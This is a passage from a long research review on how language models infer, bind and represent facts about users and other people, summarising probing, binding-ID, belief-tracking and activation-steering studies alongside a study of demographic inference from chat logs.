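| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.886 | 0.850 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.851 | 0.820 |
| QwQ 32B | 0.782 | 0.715 |

QwQ was the most consistent model and the only one that Zhong and colleagues ran with reasoning, meaning that it wrote out its thinking before answering. That fits Rayo and Elga's suggestion that thinking can unify a fragmented state of mind, but a fair test would compare the same model with reasoning on and off.

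A ratio near 1 does not necessarily mean that the model represented two different people, because a model that gave everyone much the same answers would also score close to 1. The measure, earth mover's distance, normally compares two distributions of values. If Zhong and colleagues applied it that way, the result would not depend on which question received which answer. Some mismatches are simply confusion. When asked how much confidence a Serbian clerk had in elections, Llama 3.1 8B chose the option for "a great deal", but its explanation rated his confidence as "None at all".

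Their main finding is that consistent answers can still be stereotyped. For each person, they checked whether the model's answers were closer than the person's real answers to the typical answers of that person's demographic group. If the model's answers were replaced with those of another person from the same group, this would happen about half the time. With the demographic list, it happened for 80.8% of people with GPT-5.1 and 66.9% with QwQ. The group profile account predicts this pattern, in which the model's picture of the user stays the same from question to question but is mostly that of a typical group member.

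However, a model of the individual would do the same if it contained only the person's age, education and a few similar facts. The conversations cannot settle the question, because GPT-5 generated the user's side from the same facts, without access to the real person's opinions. After the conversations, GPT-5.1's answers were closer than the person's own to the group's only 32.4% of the time, which Zhong and colleagues interpret as a partial recovery of individuality. But the average correlation between GPT-5.1's answers and the person's own fell from 0.613 with the list of facts to 0.539 after a career conversation, below the 0.584 it reached with no information about the user.

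A better test would include something the person had said. *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs* included people's earlier stances, and found that stances and demographics together gave the best predictions in most categories of belief, though not all. This result doesn't show that the model links the two, because each could improve the prediction separately.

No published study appears to have asked a model for several attributes of one user and checked whether the answers fit a single set of probabilities. Asking about each attribute separately cannot test this, because the linked and unlinked models of gender and income give identical answers to each question. A researcher could instead use the biographical box, having the model fill in gender and then income, and in a fresh copy of the conversation, income and then gender. In the linked model, 40% of the boxes should describe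 a woman with a low income, whichever field comes first. If only 30% did when income came first, the mix of users the model describes would depend on the order of the fields.

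## How facts, beliefs and goals are tied to one person

Asking whether a model links a user's gender to her income assumes that the model has attributed both to the same person. But messages often mention several people. The user who asked about a car also mentioned her mother. If she had added that her mother was 78 and retired, the model would have had to avoid attributing those facts to the user.

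Keeping each fact with the right person is called the binding problem. Suppose a text says that Greg is a nurse from Italy and Laura is a physicist from Peru. Separate probes for names, jobs and countries could detect all six items in the activations, but they would give the same readings if Greg were the physicist. The model can't have learned who has which job in training, because this Greg and this Laura first appear in the text, so the activations must contain something that links Greg to nursing.

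### Matching labels

An early account of how models do this came from Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* In one of their texts, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and the model then had to say which city one of them lived in. They proposed that the model gives each pair an abstract label, or binding ID, and adds it to the activations of both the name and the country. For the pair numbered k,

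activation of name = f(name) + b(k),

activation of country = g(country) + c(k),

where f and g represent the words themselves and b and c represent the label. When the question mentions Alice, the model looks for the country whose label matches hers.

They tested this on LLaMA 30B, an early open model from Meta. They ran the model on a second text about other people and countries, then replaced the activations for "France" with those for the first country in the second text. The model now placed Alice in the new country's capital and left Bob in Bangkok. In another test, they changed the model's information about word order so that the two countries traded places. The answers hardly changed, so the model was not simply pairing each name with the nearest country.

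The most direct test edited only the labels. Feng and Steinhardt could not observe a label by itself, but they could estimate the difference between the second label and the first by averaging over 500 samples. If the labels were (1, 0) and (0, 1), the difference would be (−1, 1). Adding it to the label on "France" gives (0, 1), and subtracting it from the label on "Thailand" gives (1, 0). The words are the same as before, but France now has Bob's label. The table shows how often the model's answers agreed with the original text:

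| Edit | Questions about the first person | Questions about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Swap the countries' labels | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Swap the names' labels | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Swap both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Guessing would have scored 0.5, so a score near zero means the model assigned each person the other's city. Swapping both sets of labels restored the original pairs, and random changes of the same size had almost no effect.

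The same edits worked in every sufficiently large model that Feng and Steinhardt tried from two families, and they worked better in larger models. Labels taken from texts about coloured shapes also worked moderately well in texts about people, with an accuracy of 0.71, compared with 0.33 for guessing among three pairs. The mechanism therefore seems to be a general way of keeping things apart, which a model could have without having a user model. One question-answering task relied on a different mechanism for this.

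### Reading whole facts from the activations

In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) used the labels to decode complete statements, such as "Greg works as a nurse", from Tulu 2 13B, a version of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions. Their texts described two people, each with a country, a job and a favourite food.

A propositional probe first runs ordinary probes on each token of the text to pick out every name, country, job and food. It then computes how well the label of each country, job and food matches each name's label, and assigns the item to the name with the best match. With the toy labels, the match between Alice and France is 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1, and the match between Alice and Thailand is 1 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0.

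Feng and colleagues looked for the part of the activations that holds the labels. They first erased the labels by moving each pair to its midpoint, so the model could only guess who lived where. They then calculated which small changes, x at the name and y at the country, would together restore the correct answers. The relevant directions come from the second derivative of F(x, y), the average probability of a correct answer, with respect to x and y. Fifty dimensions out of 5,120 were enough to swap the labels.

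They trained the probes only on texts made from simple templates, then tested them on short stories and Spanish translations. A text counted as correct only if all six facts were right:

| Text | Propositional probes | Asking the model |
|---|---|---|
| Templates | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Stories | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| Spanish translations | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| Templates after "Always answer the opposite" | 0.98 | 0.07 |

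The low scores on stories and translations come mostly from failures to recognize words. In Spanish, the food probe found the right two foods in only 58% of texts. If the four probes' errors were independent, all four would be right in about 35% of the Spanish texts, so even perfect matching could not have raised the score much above that. In the last row, an instruction to lie ruined the answers but left the decoded facts intact, which shows why direct questions are a poor guide to what the activations contain.

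The method also showed that two expressions for the same person share a label. Any record of a user would need this, because "I" in one sentence and "a nurse like me" in another must be linked to the same person. But the method can detect only the kinds of fact that researchers have prepared probes for. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes ordinary probing for propositions as far from open-ended and credits Feng and colleagues with easing this problem somewhat by building statements out of parts.

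Feng and colleagues also tested whether stereotypes interfere with binding. They compared texts about two people whose stated genders and jobs fitted the stereotype with texts that contradicted it. The model's answers were biased toward the stereotype, and the matches between labels were too, though much less. If that is right, a stereotype can affect both the model's answers and which person it attaches a fact to, and correcting the answers would leave any wrongly attached facts in place.

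More recent evidence suggests that stereotypes have only a small effect on what the model records. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, used the same kind of text. In one example, a nurse lives in Singapore, a CEO lives in Canada, the person in Singapore is male and the person in Canada is female. Their method assigned the gender to the right person 95% of the time when the text fitted the stereotype and 94% when it did not. They studied newer models and used a different probe, and either difference could explain the smaller gap. The result still supports the view that a model can record an unusual combination of facts as stated.

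### More people and more facts

Two people with one fact each is an easy case. Feng and colleagues warned that their matching score might be too noisy for more than two people. The first accounts of binding also relied heavily on the order in which a text introduces things. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested how well that order explains the answers when a text introduces more things.

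In one of their texts, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is about Tim. In a second text, Ann comes second and loves pie, and the question is about Ann. The researchers copied the activations at the end of the second question into the model's run on the first text, just before the model retrieved its answer. If those activations mean "the second pair", the model should answer "jam". If they mean "whatever goes with Ann", it should answer "ale", and if they point directly to the word "pie", it should answer "pie".

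The models used all three mechanisms. In longer lists, with 20 groups of three linked items, position controlled the answer at the start and end but explained only about 20% of Gemma 2 2B's behaviour in the middle, where the other two mechanisms mattered more. Many of the remaining answers came from neighbouring groups. The pattern held across nine models, and a formula combining the three mechanisms agreed 95% with the models' predictions. In a long conversation about a user's family and colleagues, we might expect a model to attribute a fact from the middle to the wrong person more often than one from the beginning, although the experiment used lists, not chats.

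A user model also needs several facts about one person. Dai and colleagues wrote texts in which Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose comes from Austin and lives in Berlin. They could recover two numbers from the activations at each city, one for the person and one for the relation. Austin is at (2, 1) because Jose is the second person and "comes from" is the first relation, and Berlin is at (2, 2). The numbers place the cities in a grid with a row for each person and a column for each relation. Jose's row resembles Grundy's record of a reader, but lacks the confidence ratings and justifications.

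Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B appear to use this grid. Dai and colleagues tested this with questions such as "Sean is to Phoenix as Jose is to what?" When they shifted the relation number on "Phoenix" from 1 to 2, the score of the original answer, Austin, fell and the score of Berlin rose. Disrupting the grid made the models' answers much less accurate, while disrupting random directions had little effect. The researchers could still read the numbers when they left out some facts or changed their order. However, the texts were synthetic, and in real documents they could identify the grid only when the text resembled their training examples.

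A language model may not combine the facts about a person into a single summary. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.1 70B as it read about the changing contents of boxes, and found that the activations at the final token did not consistently encode the contents of all the boxes. The facts may remain at the words that state them until a question requires them. If facts about a user are handled the same way, the model would have something between a standing picture of the user and answers worked out on demand.

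### Recording what someone believes

A belief is harder to record than a job because it may be false, so the model has to store what the person thinks as well as what is true. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) used stories such as one in which a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and a colleague swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version of the story but not in the other.

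Researchers trained probes on the attention heads of Mistral 7B, the components that move information between tokens. They tested whether the probes could identify what was in a pitcher and what a character named Noor believed was in it. Probes on many heads could identify the real contents. Most did no better than chance at identifying Noor's belief, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers exceeded 80% accuracy. Steering the model toward "Noor thinks so, but it isn't true" raised its accuracy about false beliefs from 0.33 to 0.66. It also lowered accuracy about true beliefs from 0.95 to 0.85, so the steering partly just made the model more likely to predict that people are wrong.

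*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traced how a model retrieves a character's belief. The model read stories in which, for example, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee, and answered questions such as what Carla believes the cup contains. Each experiment used 80 examples that the model had answered correctly. The researchers found that the model labels each character, object and drink as first or second. It stores the labels for Bob and the bottle alongside "beer", and uses the labels for the character and object in the question to look up the right drink.

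One experiment shows that the model first retrieves the drink's position in the story and only later the drink itself. The researchers wrote a second story with new drinks and the order of the characters reversed, so that the correct answer, tea, came first. They then copied the activations at the end of this story's question into the model's run on the original story, where the correct answer was coffee. When they copied from the last part of the network, after layer 56 of Llama 3 70B, the model answered "tea". When they copied from layers 34 to 52, it answered "beer", which is wrong in both stories. The activations at those layers encoded "the first drink", which was beer in the original story.

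The model can also use one fact about a character to update another, which goes beyond storing separate facts about each character. It normally answers "unknown" when asked what Bob believes is in Carla's cup, but it answers "coffee" if the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions. To do this, it uses the earlier sentence about Bob observing Carla, and Prakash and colleagues found the result at the tokens of the question and answer. But the prompt stated the rule that characters believe only what they do or observe, whereas users don't supply rules for interpreting their own beliefs. Most of the smaller models also could not apply the rule reliably.

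### Combining a belief with a goal

What people do depends on their beliefs and goals together. Noor wants to use oat milk. If she thinks the pitcher contains it, she will pour from the pitcher, even though it holds almond milk. Zhu and colleagues' comparison of older models shows that getting the belief right does not guarantee getting the action right. These are their scores on stories with a false belief, where guessing would score 0.5:

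| Model | Belief, from what the character saw | Action, from belief and goal | Belief, from the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0.45 |
| Claude 2 | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.53 |

GPT-3.5 scored 0.19, far below chance, because it usually predicted that the character would act on the truth, as though Noor knew about the almond milk. GPT-4 predicted actions much better but could hardly infer the belief when told the action. A model with a coherent picture of a person could predict an action from a belief and a goal, and infer the belief from the action and the goal.

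Those models are now old. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that frontier models match people on many tests of this kind, though small changes to the format can still disrupt their performance. It also reports that models which correctly predict someone's mental state do not always behave in line with the prediction. A chatbot could therefore correctly state what a user believes and still give advice that ignores it.

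All of these tests concern characters in a story. Two studies described earlier come closer to testing what a model infers about the user. The first, in which users implied whether they thought the Great Wall is visible from space, measured beliefs but not goals. The second found that inferred intent and scepticism about AI lie along nearly the same direction in the activations, though its mix of prompts may explain that. Neither result shows whether the goals a model infers fit with the beliefs it infers.

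A user's version of Noor's problem is easy to construct. Suppose someone writes, "I'm cutting out caffeine, so I've switched to green tea. What else could I drink in the evening?" Her goal is to avoid caffeine, and she apparently believes that green tea has none. A model that put the two together would tell her it does. A researcher could vary the goal (avoiding caffeine or avoiding sugar) and the belief (that green tea has no caffeine, or that it has some) and count how often the reply corrects her:

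| | Thinks green tea has no caffeine | Knows it has some |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding caffeine | 90% | 10% |
| Avoiding sugar | 10% | 10% |

These invented figures would suggest that the model combined the goal with the belief, because neither has an effect alone. If the two cells next to the 90% were both 50%, each cue would add 40 points, which is what separate guesses might produce. The researcher could also attribute the belief to the user's sister. If the model then corrected the user for the sister's mistake, it would have tied the belief to the wrong person.

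### Facts that nobody stated

Binding is compatible with all four accounts of the user model. The experiments on jobs and countries mostly paired them at random, so the mechanism has to work for any combination, including unlikely ones. This makes it good at recording what a user says about herself, but the job it records need not affect the country it records. A model that makes separate guesses could therefore still bind every guess to the right person.

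The experiment with Alice and Bob shows that the model does more than store facts under each person's label. The text never mentioned Paris or Bangkok, so when the researchers swapped the labels, the model had to work out each person's city from the newly assigned country. But this took only one fact about each person. A harder test would describe a lawyer with a Harvard degree and a carpenter who left school at 16, then swap the labels on their jobs. Without changing the text, this would create the carpenter with a Harvard degree whom Kunda and her colleagues asked people to imagine. If the model then described him as someone who had turned down a professional career, it would have used his education and his job together.

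Inferred attributes raise a further difficulty, because the labels in these experiments are attached to words. "Nurse" and "France" appear in the text, but the message about the car contains no word for "under 25". The model might store the inferred age at "I", at "Mum" or at the end of the message, and it might not label it as the user's at all. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's probes had to separate the user from a neighbour of a different class, but only when the text stated their attributes. To test inferred attributes, a researcher could have a user write that she is looking for a quiet hobby while her daughter revises for her exams and goes to parties. If the daughter's parties lowered the model's estimate of the user's age, the model would have attached an inference about the daughter to the user.

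## What happens to the rest when one attribute is edited

Researchers can edit a user's inferred gender in a model's activations while keeping her words the same. This can show whether the model lowers its estimate of her income because it has inferred that she is a woman, which changing her words cannot show.

In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues edited 13 attributes this way, one at a time, in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 3 7B. Five of the attributes are social: gender, continent, education, income and political orientation. The other eight describe how the user approaches the chatbot, and include intent, trust in AI, tolerance of its errors and emotional state.

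### Thirteen attributes in 128 numbers

Holmov and colleagues first asked each model a multiple-choice question about one attribute of the user after a conversation, and recorded the probability of each answer letter. They averaged these probabilities over at least four versions of the question, with the options in different positions, to get a belief distribution, such as 0.70 for "male", 0.25 for "female" and 0.05 for "non-binary". This distribution describes the model's own answers, which may be wrong about the user.

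They then compressed these beliefs into a short list of numbers, the user vector, using two identical copies of the language model. The copy called the teacher processes the conversation. Its activations at the last token, at one chosen layer, form a list h of 4,096 numbers. A matrix A, the read map, turns them into a user vector v of 128 numbers:

v = A × h.

The other copy, the student, processes only the multiple-choice question. A matrix B, the write map, turns the user vector into a change in the student's activations g at the same layer:

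g′ = g + B × v.

The student's input contains nothing from the conversation, so all information about the user has to come through v. Training adjusts only A and B, to bring the student's answers close to the recorded ones. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the recorded distribution b and the student's distribution s, averaged over all conversations and attributes:

D(b ‖ s) = Σ b(value) × ln [b(value) / s(value)].

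If the student gave 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05 in the example above, the divergence would be about 0.09. It would be 0 if the answers were identical.

The researchers compute a single vector before the model receives any of the 13 questions, and that vector supplies all the answers. This suggests a unified user model, but the vector's compactness is weak evidence for one, because the vector is large enough to hold 13 unrelated guesses. The 13 attributes have 44 possible values in total. The probabilities for each attribute sum to 1, so one probability per attribute is redundant. Specifying 13 separate guesses therefore takes only 44 − 13 = 31 numbers, and the vector has four times that many.

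Training could also create links that the language model lacks. The same A and B serve every attribute, so if a model's answers about gender and income usually go together, training may produce a direction that improves both. The vector might also convey only that the conversation was about nursing, and the student could then infer a gender or an income when asked, as in the account of on-demand answers.

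To edit an attribute, Holmov and colleagues subtracted the average user vector for one value from the average for another, for instance that of users the model took for men from that of users it took for women. They scaled the difference to a chosen strength and added it to the activations through B. They did this for 86 pairs of values, with 50 conversations per pair, and repeated the multiple-choice questions. For comparison, they also steered with differences between full activations and with random directions of the same size. The table shows how often the answer about the target attribute flipped:

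| Model | User vector | Full activations | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78% | 21% | 13% |
| Qwen3 8B | 51% | 38% | 27% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 44% | 21% | 15% |

The write map, B, explains much of the user vector's advantage. When the researchers replaced it with a random matrix, the edits became less effective for 85 of the 86 pairs in Llama, 71 in OLMo and 62 in Qwen. But B was trained on multiple-choice answers, and the flips are changes in those same answers, so they are evidence about self-report more than about revealed belief. Holmov and colleagues also show edits that changed a story's main character and a film recommendation, but they don't report how often such edits worked.

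### The other twelve attributes

In Llama, editing one attribute also flipped the answers about the other twelve 37% of the time on average. Holmov and colleagues call the edits selective because the answers about the target attribute flipped about twice as often, 78% of the time. The 37% matters more for whether Llama holds one unified model of the user, and it has at least three explanations.

Suppose an edit from "man" to "woman" also lowers the model's estimate of the user's income. The drop may be a warranted inference, since the estimate should fall somewhat if women in the relevant population earn less and the conversation contains no better evidence. The drop may instead come from a group profile, in which case the estimate would fall even for a user who has said she is a partner in a law firm. Or the edit may have been imprecise and changed the income estimate directly.

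Editing one attribute is quite likely to change others too, because the steering direction is a difference between averages. In the earlier example with one number for each attribute, correlated data produced a gender direction of (2, 1.2). Adding it would change the income number 60% as much as the gender number. In Llama, the other attributes flipped 47% as often as the target (37/78).

Some of the flips may also be noise. *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* (2026), which steers a model's own personality, measures side effects by how far the other traits move, on average, per unit of movement in the target. A similar ratio for Llama's user attributes, without the flips that random steering would cause anyway, is

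(0.37 − r) / (0.78 − 0.13),

where r is how often random steering flips the other twelve. Holmov and colleagues report the random rate only for the target. If r is also 0.13, the ratio is 0.37. If r is 0.25, the ratio falls to 0.18, and if r is 0.37 there is nothing left to explain.

There are reasons to expect r to exceed 0.13. The researchers kept only conversations in which the model's preferred answer about the target led the next one by at least 0.05. They describe no such filter for the other attributes, so some of those answers may have been almost tied. Even without an edit, 22% to 28% of the individual versions of a question, depending on the model, produced an answer that differed from the majority answer. The researchers also chose the edit strength that flipped the target most often, and the strengths they tried went up to nearly twice the typical size of Llama's activations.

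Work on models' own personalities suggests that the side effects of steering aren't always proportional to the overlap between directions. In *PERSONA* (2026), the directions for "nervous" and "careless" had a correlation of 0.60, but steering toward "nervous" moved the score for "careless" only 18% as much as it moved the score for "nervous". *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) removed the overlap by making the directions perpendicular, but this made steering much weaker, and the paper suggests that some traits depend on shared structure. Doing the same with user attributes might remove a real link between them along with the imprecision.

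A better way to detect an imprecise edit is to check the layer at which the income reading first changes. If the gender edit also changes income directly, an income probe's reading will shift at the edited layer, by an amount that follows from the angle between the gender and income directions. If the model instead infers a lower income from the edited gender, the reading should change only in later layers. Editing income and probing gender would not separate these explanations, because the two directions overlap equally in both cases.

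Using several steering methods would also help, since a link inside the model should produce similar side effects whichever method changes the gender attribute. *SteeringSafety* (2025) found that the side effects of steering on safety-related behaviour depended on the combination of method, model and target. Any single set of side effects is therefore weak evidence about how a model links attributes.

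If a cross-attribute change remains after these checks, researchers can use stated facts to test whether it comes from a group profile. They would make the same edit to gender in two sets of conversations, one in which the user says she is a law-firm partner and one in which she doesn't mention her job. If the model represents the user as an individual, her stated job should make gender irrelevant to its estimate of her income, so the edit should change that estimate only in the second set.

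The closest existing test, by Fuentes and Mueller, used phrases about the user instead of edits. Naming a relevant profession did not consistently shrink the demographic gaps in inferred expertise, and many of these gaps did not appear in the replies. Steering toward expertise raised the reading level of the replies. Stating a high or low income also affected reading level, but stating a different race or gender barely did. Changing one attribute can therefore change what the model infers about another while making little difference to the replies the user gets.

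### A single judgement of good and bad users

Some attributes may change together because the model hardly distinguishes them. The obvious candidates are intent, trust in AI, tolerance of its errors and style of interaction, whose directions are nearly parallel (an average cosine of 0.91). Some alignment is reasonable, since someone hostile to a chatbot is probably more likely to be misusing it, but 0.91 seems too high for a model of individuals. A person with bad intentions may be polite and trust AI completely, and a harmless user may be rude after a useless answer.

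The four directions still differ. At a cosine of 0.91, the part of one direction perpendicular to the other is √(1 − 0.91²) ≈ 0.41 times its full length, which might be enough to represent a polite user with bad intentions. A researcher could check by varying politeness and intent independently. If the model's estimate of intent changed with politeness even when intent stayed the same, the model would be better described as making a single judgement of whether the user is good or bad.

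These four attributes cannot produce the 37% on their own. If editing any one of them always flipped the other three, and all remaining answers flipped 13% of the time, the average would be only about 20% with each of the 13 attributes counted equally as a target. Either other attributes also change together, or random steering flips non-target attributes more often than the target.

Psychologists often describe impressions of people along two dimensions, warmth (a person's intentions) and competence (the ability to carry them out). Intent and hostility clearly belong to warmth, and trust and tolerance arguably do too. The directions for these four attributes could therefore be nearly parallel even in a model that judges competence separately. That would be a narrower effect than a halo effect, which would extend to the model's whole impression of the person.

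Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, found both dimensions in Qwen2.5 7B. They had the model write as characters with opposite traits, such as joyful and miserable, and derived directions for 385 traits from its activations. The relations among these directions correlated at 0.77 with those in millions of human ratings of fictional characters. The main component resembled competence and accounted for 37% of the variation in the directions, while the next resembled warmth and accounted for 22%. However, these are traits of characters the model plays, and the study did not test whether the model uses this structure.

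Some evidence suggests the same division for users. In *Artificial Impressions*, Deas and McKeown (2025) trained separate probes for the warmth and competence of a message's writer in three small models. On 2,000 real messages, a lower competence reading predicted more hedging in all three models' replies, while warmth had no consistent relation to hedging. Readings were also lower for texts in African American Language than for matched texts in mainstream English, far more clearly for competence than for warmth. A single scale of good and bad users would not easily produce either pattern.

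Holmov and colleagues could apply this distinction to their data by measuring the angle between benign intent and attributes closer to competence, such as education and the complexity of the user's reasoning. The result matters in practice because a model's refusals depend partly on the intent it infers.

### The default user

Most of a user vector is the same for everyone. The vectors had an average cosine of about 0.9 with their overall mean, which leaves roughly 1 − 0.9² ≈ 20% of their squared length to distinguish one user from another. Holmov and colleagues' probes classified the mean as a European man with a middle income, no political leaning, a neutral mood and benign intentions. Only the prediction of benign intentions was confident, at 0.98. Taking the most common value of each attribute separately could produce the same description, so it need not reflect a unified picture of a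 person.

The confident reading of intent is surprising because more than half of the conversations were adversarial prompts. The models apparently classified many of the people who wrote those prompts as harmless. If so, the two sources of text do not correspond closely to the two kinds of intent, so mixing the sources is less likely to have been the only cause of the 0.91.

The three models also arrange users similarly. Holmov and colleagues measured this with centred kernel alignment, which compares the similarities between users in one model with those in another after removing the mean. A value of 1 means the patterns match. The average was 0.75, against 0.01 for shuffled data. They then rotated one model's user vectors to fit another's and looked at cases where the two models had inferred different values. Applied to the rotated vectors, the second model's probe gave the first model's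 inference 53% to 54% of the time, compared with 30% after a random rotation.

Because the three models agree, a mistaken inference in one may well turn up in another. Their agreement is poor evidence that each holds a unified model of the user, because models that guessed each attribute separately from the same conversations could agree just as well.

A different comparison bears more directly on whether the model has one estimate of each attribute. The researchers put statements such as "I don't have much money" in front of 100 ordinary requests and trained probes on the resulting activations. They compared these with probes trained on the models' inferences from natural conversations. Scores are macro F1, and guessing would give about 0.34:

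| Trained on | Tested on | Llama | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated facts | Stated facts | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Stated facts | Natural conversations | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Natural conversations | Natural conversations | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Natural conversations | Stated facts | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.65 |

Holmov and colleagues conclude that stated facts can produce quite different representations than natural conversation does. That would be a problem for the many studies that train probes on statements like "I'm a woman". But each value had only four phrasings, which appeared in both the training and test data, so the first set of probes may have just learned to recognize the phrases. The last row is more informative. In Llama, probes trained on inferred attributes worked just as well on stated ones, which suggests that the model's representations of stated and inferred attributes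 at least partly overlap.

### Removing one attribute and keeping another

Yan and colleagues removed attributes instead of replacing them. Each conversation they used hinted at two attributes, such as race and gender. They computed the average shift in activations that each kind of hint caused, subtracted the part the two shifts shared, and suppressed one of the resulting directions while the model recommended films.

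In Mistral 7B, suppressing gender reduced the share of films associated with a gender by 17 percentage points and left the share associated with race almost unchanged. In Qwen3 8B, suppressing race reduced the share of race-related films by 13 points but also reduced the share of age-related films by 10. Across 18 combinations of model, attribute pair and target, the suppressed attribute's content fell significantly in seven, and the other attribute's content stayed the same in only three of those seven.

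The Mistral result shows that a model can respond to two attributes separately, at least when it recommends films. The Qwen result is harder to explain by overlapping directions, because the researchers had already subtracted the shared part. It may mean that Qwen links race and age. However, the largest effects came from edits several times stronger than exact removal, and edits that strong may disturb other things.

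When the same experiments combined two kinds of hint, the recommendations moved 28% to 38% less than the sum of the two separate shifts. The attributes may interact, but independent effects could also produce this gap. For example, if any change of wording moves the list by 0.2, and hints of race and gender each add 0.1, then each hint alone moves the list by 0.3. Both together move it by 0.4, which is a third less than the sum of 0.6.

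Better evidence of interaction comes from cases where one attribute changes the effect of another. In Llama 3 8B, hints that the user was Black rather than White raised the share of race-related films by 26 points when the user also seemed to be a woman, but by only 10 when the user seemed to be a man. Adding two separate guesses would not produce this difference, but combining the evidence about an individual might, and so might a stereotype of Black women in particular. Such cases were rare, with only 12 of 405 comparisons remaining significant after correction for the number of tests.

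### Where an inferred attribute takes effect

An edit can fail to change other attributes because the researcher made it at the wrong layer. Holmov and colleagues edited all 13 attributes at a single layer in each model, choosing the one that worked best on average for both reading and steering. The best layer for reading an attribute may have little influence on the reply.

In *Encoded Early, Used Late*, Okamoto and Sarti (2026) studied this gap for expertise. They had Llama 3.3 70B play both speakers in 28 conversations about planning a research project. Each speaker was a high-school student, a junior researcher, a researcher or a professor. They told both speakers not to mention their credentials, so the model had to infer the partner's level from the partner's messages.

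Probes read the activations just before each new message. Their accuracy for the partner's level peaked at 79% at layer 8 of 80, and by layer 40 it had fallen close to the 25% expected from guessing. Their accuracy for the speaker's own level, which the instructions stated, stayed above 60% at every layer.

A baseline built from five style features, such as hedging and sentence length, scored only 32%, but the pairings were more predictive. For example, high-school students never talked to each other. A classifier given only the speaker's level could have guessed the partner's correctly 43% of the time. The early signal is still well above 43%.

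Okamoto and Sarti then took pairs of conversations that differed in the partner's level. They added the difference between the two sets of activations to one conversation at a chosen layer, and took a reading from a probe at the last layer they had sampled. If p is that probe's confidence in the other conversation's level, the effect of the edit is

E = (p after edit − p before edit) / (p in the other conversation − p before edit).

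The edit's effect was 0.01 at layer 8, where the partner's level was easiest to read, but 0.86 at layer 36 and above 0.90 from layer 40. Edits at late layers also changed about a third of the five most likely next tokens. Okamoto and Sarti conclude that the model represents a partner's expertise early but uses it only from about the middle of the network, whereas it uses a stated attribute without this delay.

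The rise may have a less interesting explanation, which is that an edit near the end of the network leaves little processing to undo it. E would then approach 1 for almost any difference between two conversations. If an early edit changes only the last token, later layers can also collect the original clues again from the partner's messages. The model would then be using the partner's expertise all along, but fetching it when needed. The random edit of the same size used as a control does not test this explanation. Swapping the conversation's topic instead of the partner's level would be a better control. The last-layer probe is also a weak measure, because the partner's level was barely readable in the later layers.

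Other evidence supports the point that information a probe can read from a model need not affect the model's next token. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, switched off features in Gemma 2 2B that contributed to a probe's reading of toxicity but not to the next token. The reading fell by about 60%, and the next token never changed. When they switched off features that contributed only to the next token, the token changed every time and the reading hardly changed.

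It is still unclear whether different user attributes take effect in the same place in a model. Yan and colleagues ranked layers separately for each group by copying activations from a conversation with hints into a neutral one. They then pooled the ten most important layers for every group in a pair of attributes, which gave between 12 and 26 distinct layers, depending on the model and the pair. A higher total means less overlap, ranging from almost the same layers for all the groups at 12 to considerable differences at 26. But neighbouring layers have similar activations, so small errors in the ranking could inflate the total.

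Holmov and colleagues' single-layer edits also worked unevenly. They flipped trust in AI and tolerance of errors in at least 86% of cases in every model, but flipped the user's continent in only 18% of cases in Qwen and 32% in OLMo. Continent may take effect elsewhere in the model, or it may be harder to steer because it has six possible values. Choi and colleagues, who steered through a trained decoder, also found that steering was much more effective across all layers than at a single layer.

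Finding two attributes at the same site, or at different sites, would not show whether the model links them. Unlinked attributes can share a site because every inference that affects the next word has to reach the last token somehow. If a model infers a user's income partly from her gender, it must work out the income after the gender, in a deeper layer or at a later token. Editing the gender after the model has worked out the income would then leave the income unchanged, even though the two are linked. To find the link, a researcher would have to repeat the edit at many layers and follow the income reading through the layers above each one.

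## Evidence from real conversations and deployed assistants

Outside researchers can study what people write to widely used commercial assistants, how the replies change with the user, and what the assistants record about users for later conversations, but they cannot edit the assistants' activations.

For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected complete ChatGPT histories, totaling 1.24 million messages, from people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They filtered out messages in which users stated their own demographics, such as "As a single mother", and gave the rest to Llama 3.3 70B. They used three separate prompts to have the model infer each user's age bracket, gender and country, then compared its answers for 1,057 users with those users' recorded details.

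The scores are weighted F1, which averages the score for each group in proportion to its size. The text baseline is a classifier trained on word frequencies, style and topics:

| Attribute | Always the most common answer | Text baseline | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |

These scores measure a model's self-report when it reads someone else's transcript, not what ChatGPT assumed when it replied to these users. The filter also removed the best evidence about each user as an individual, so the errors show what a model infers from indirect cues.

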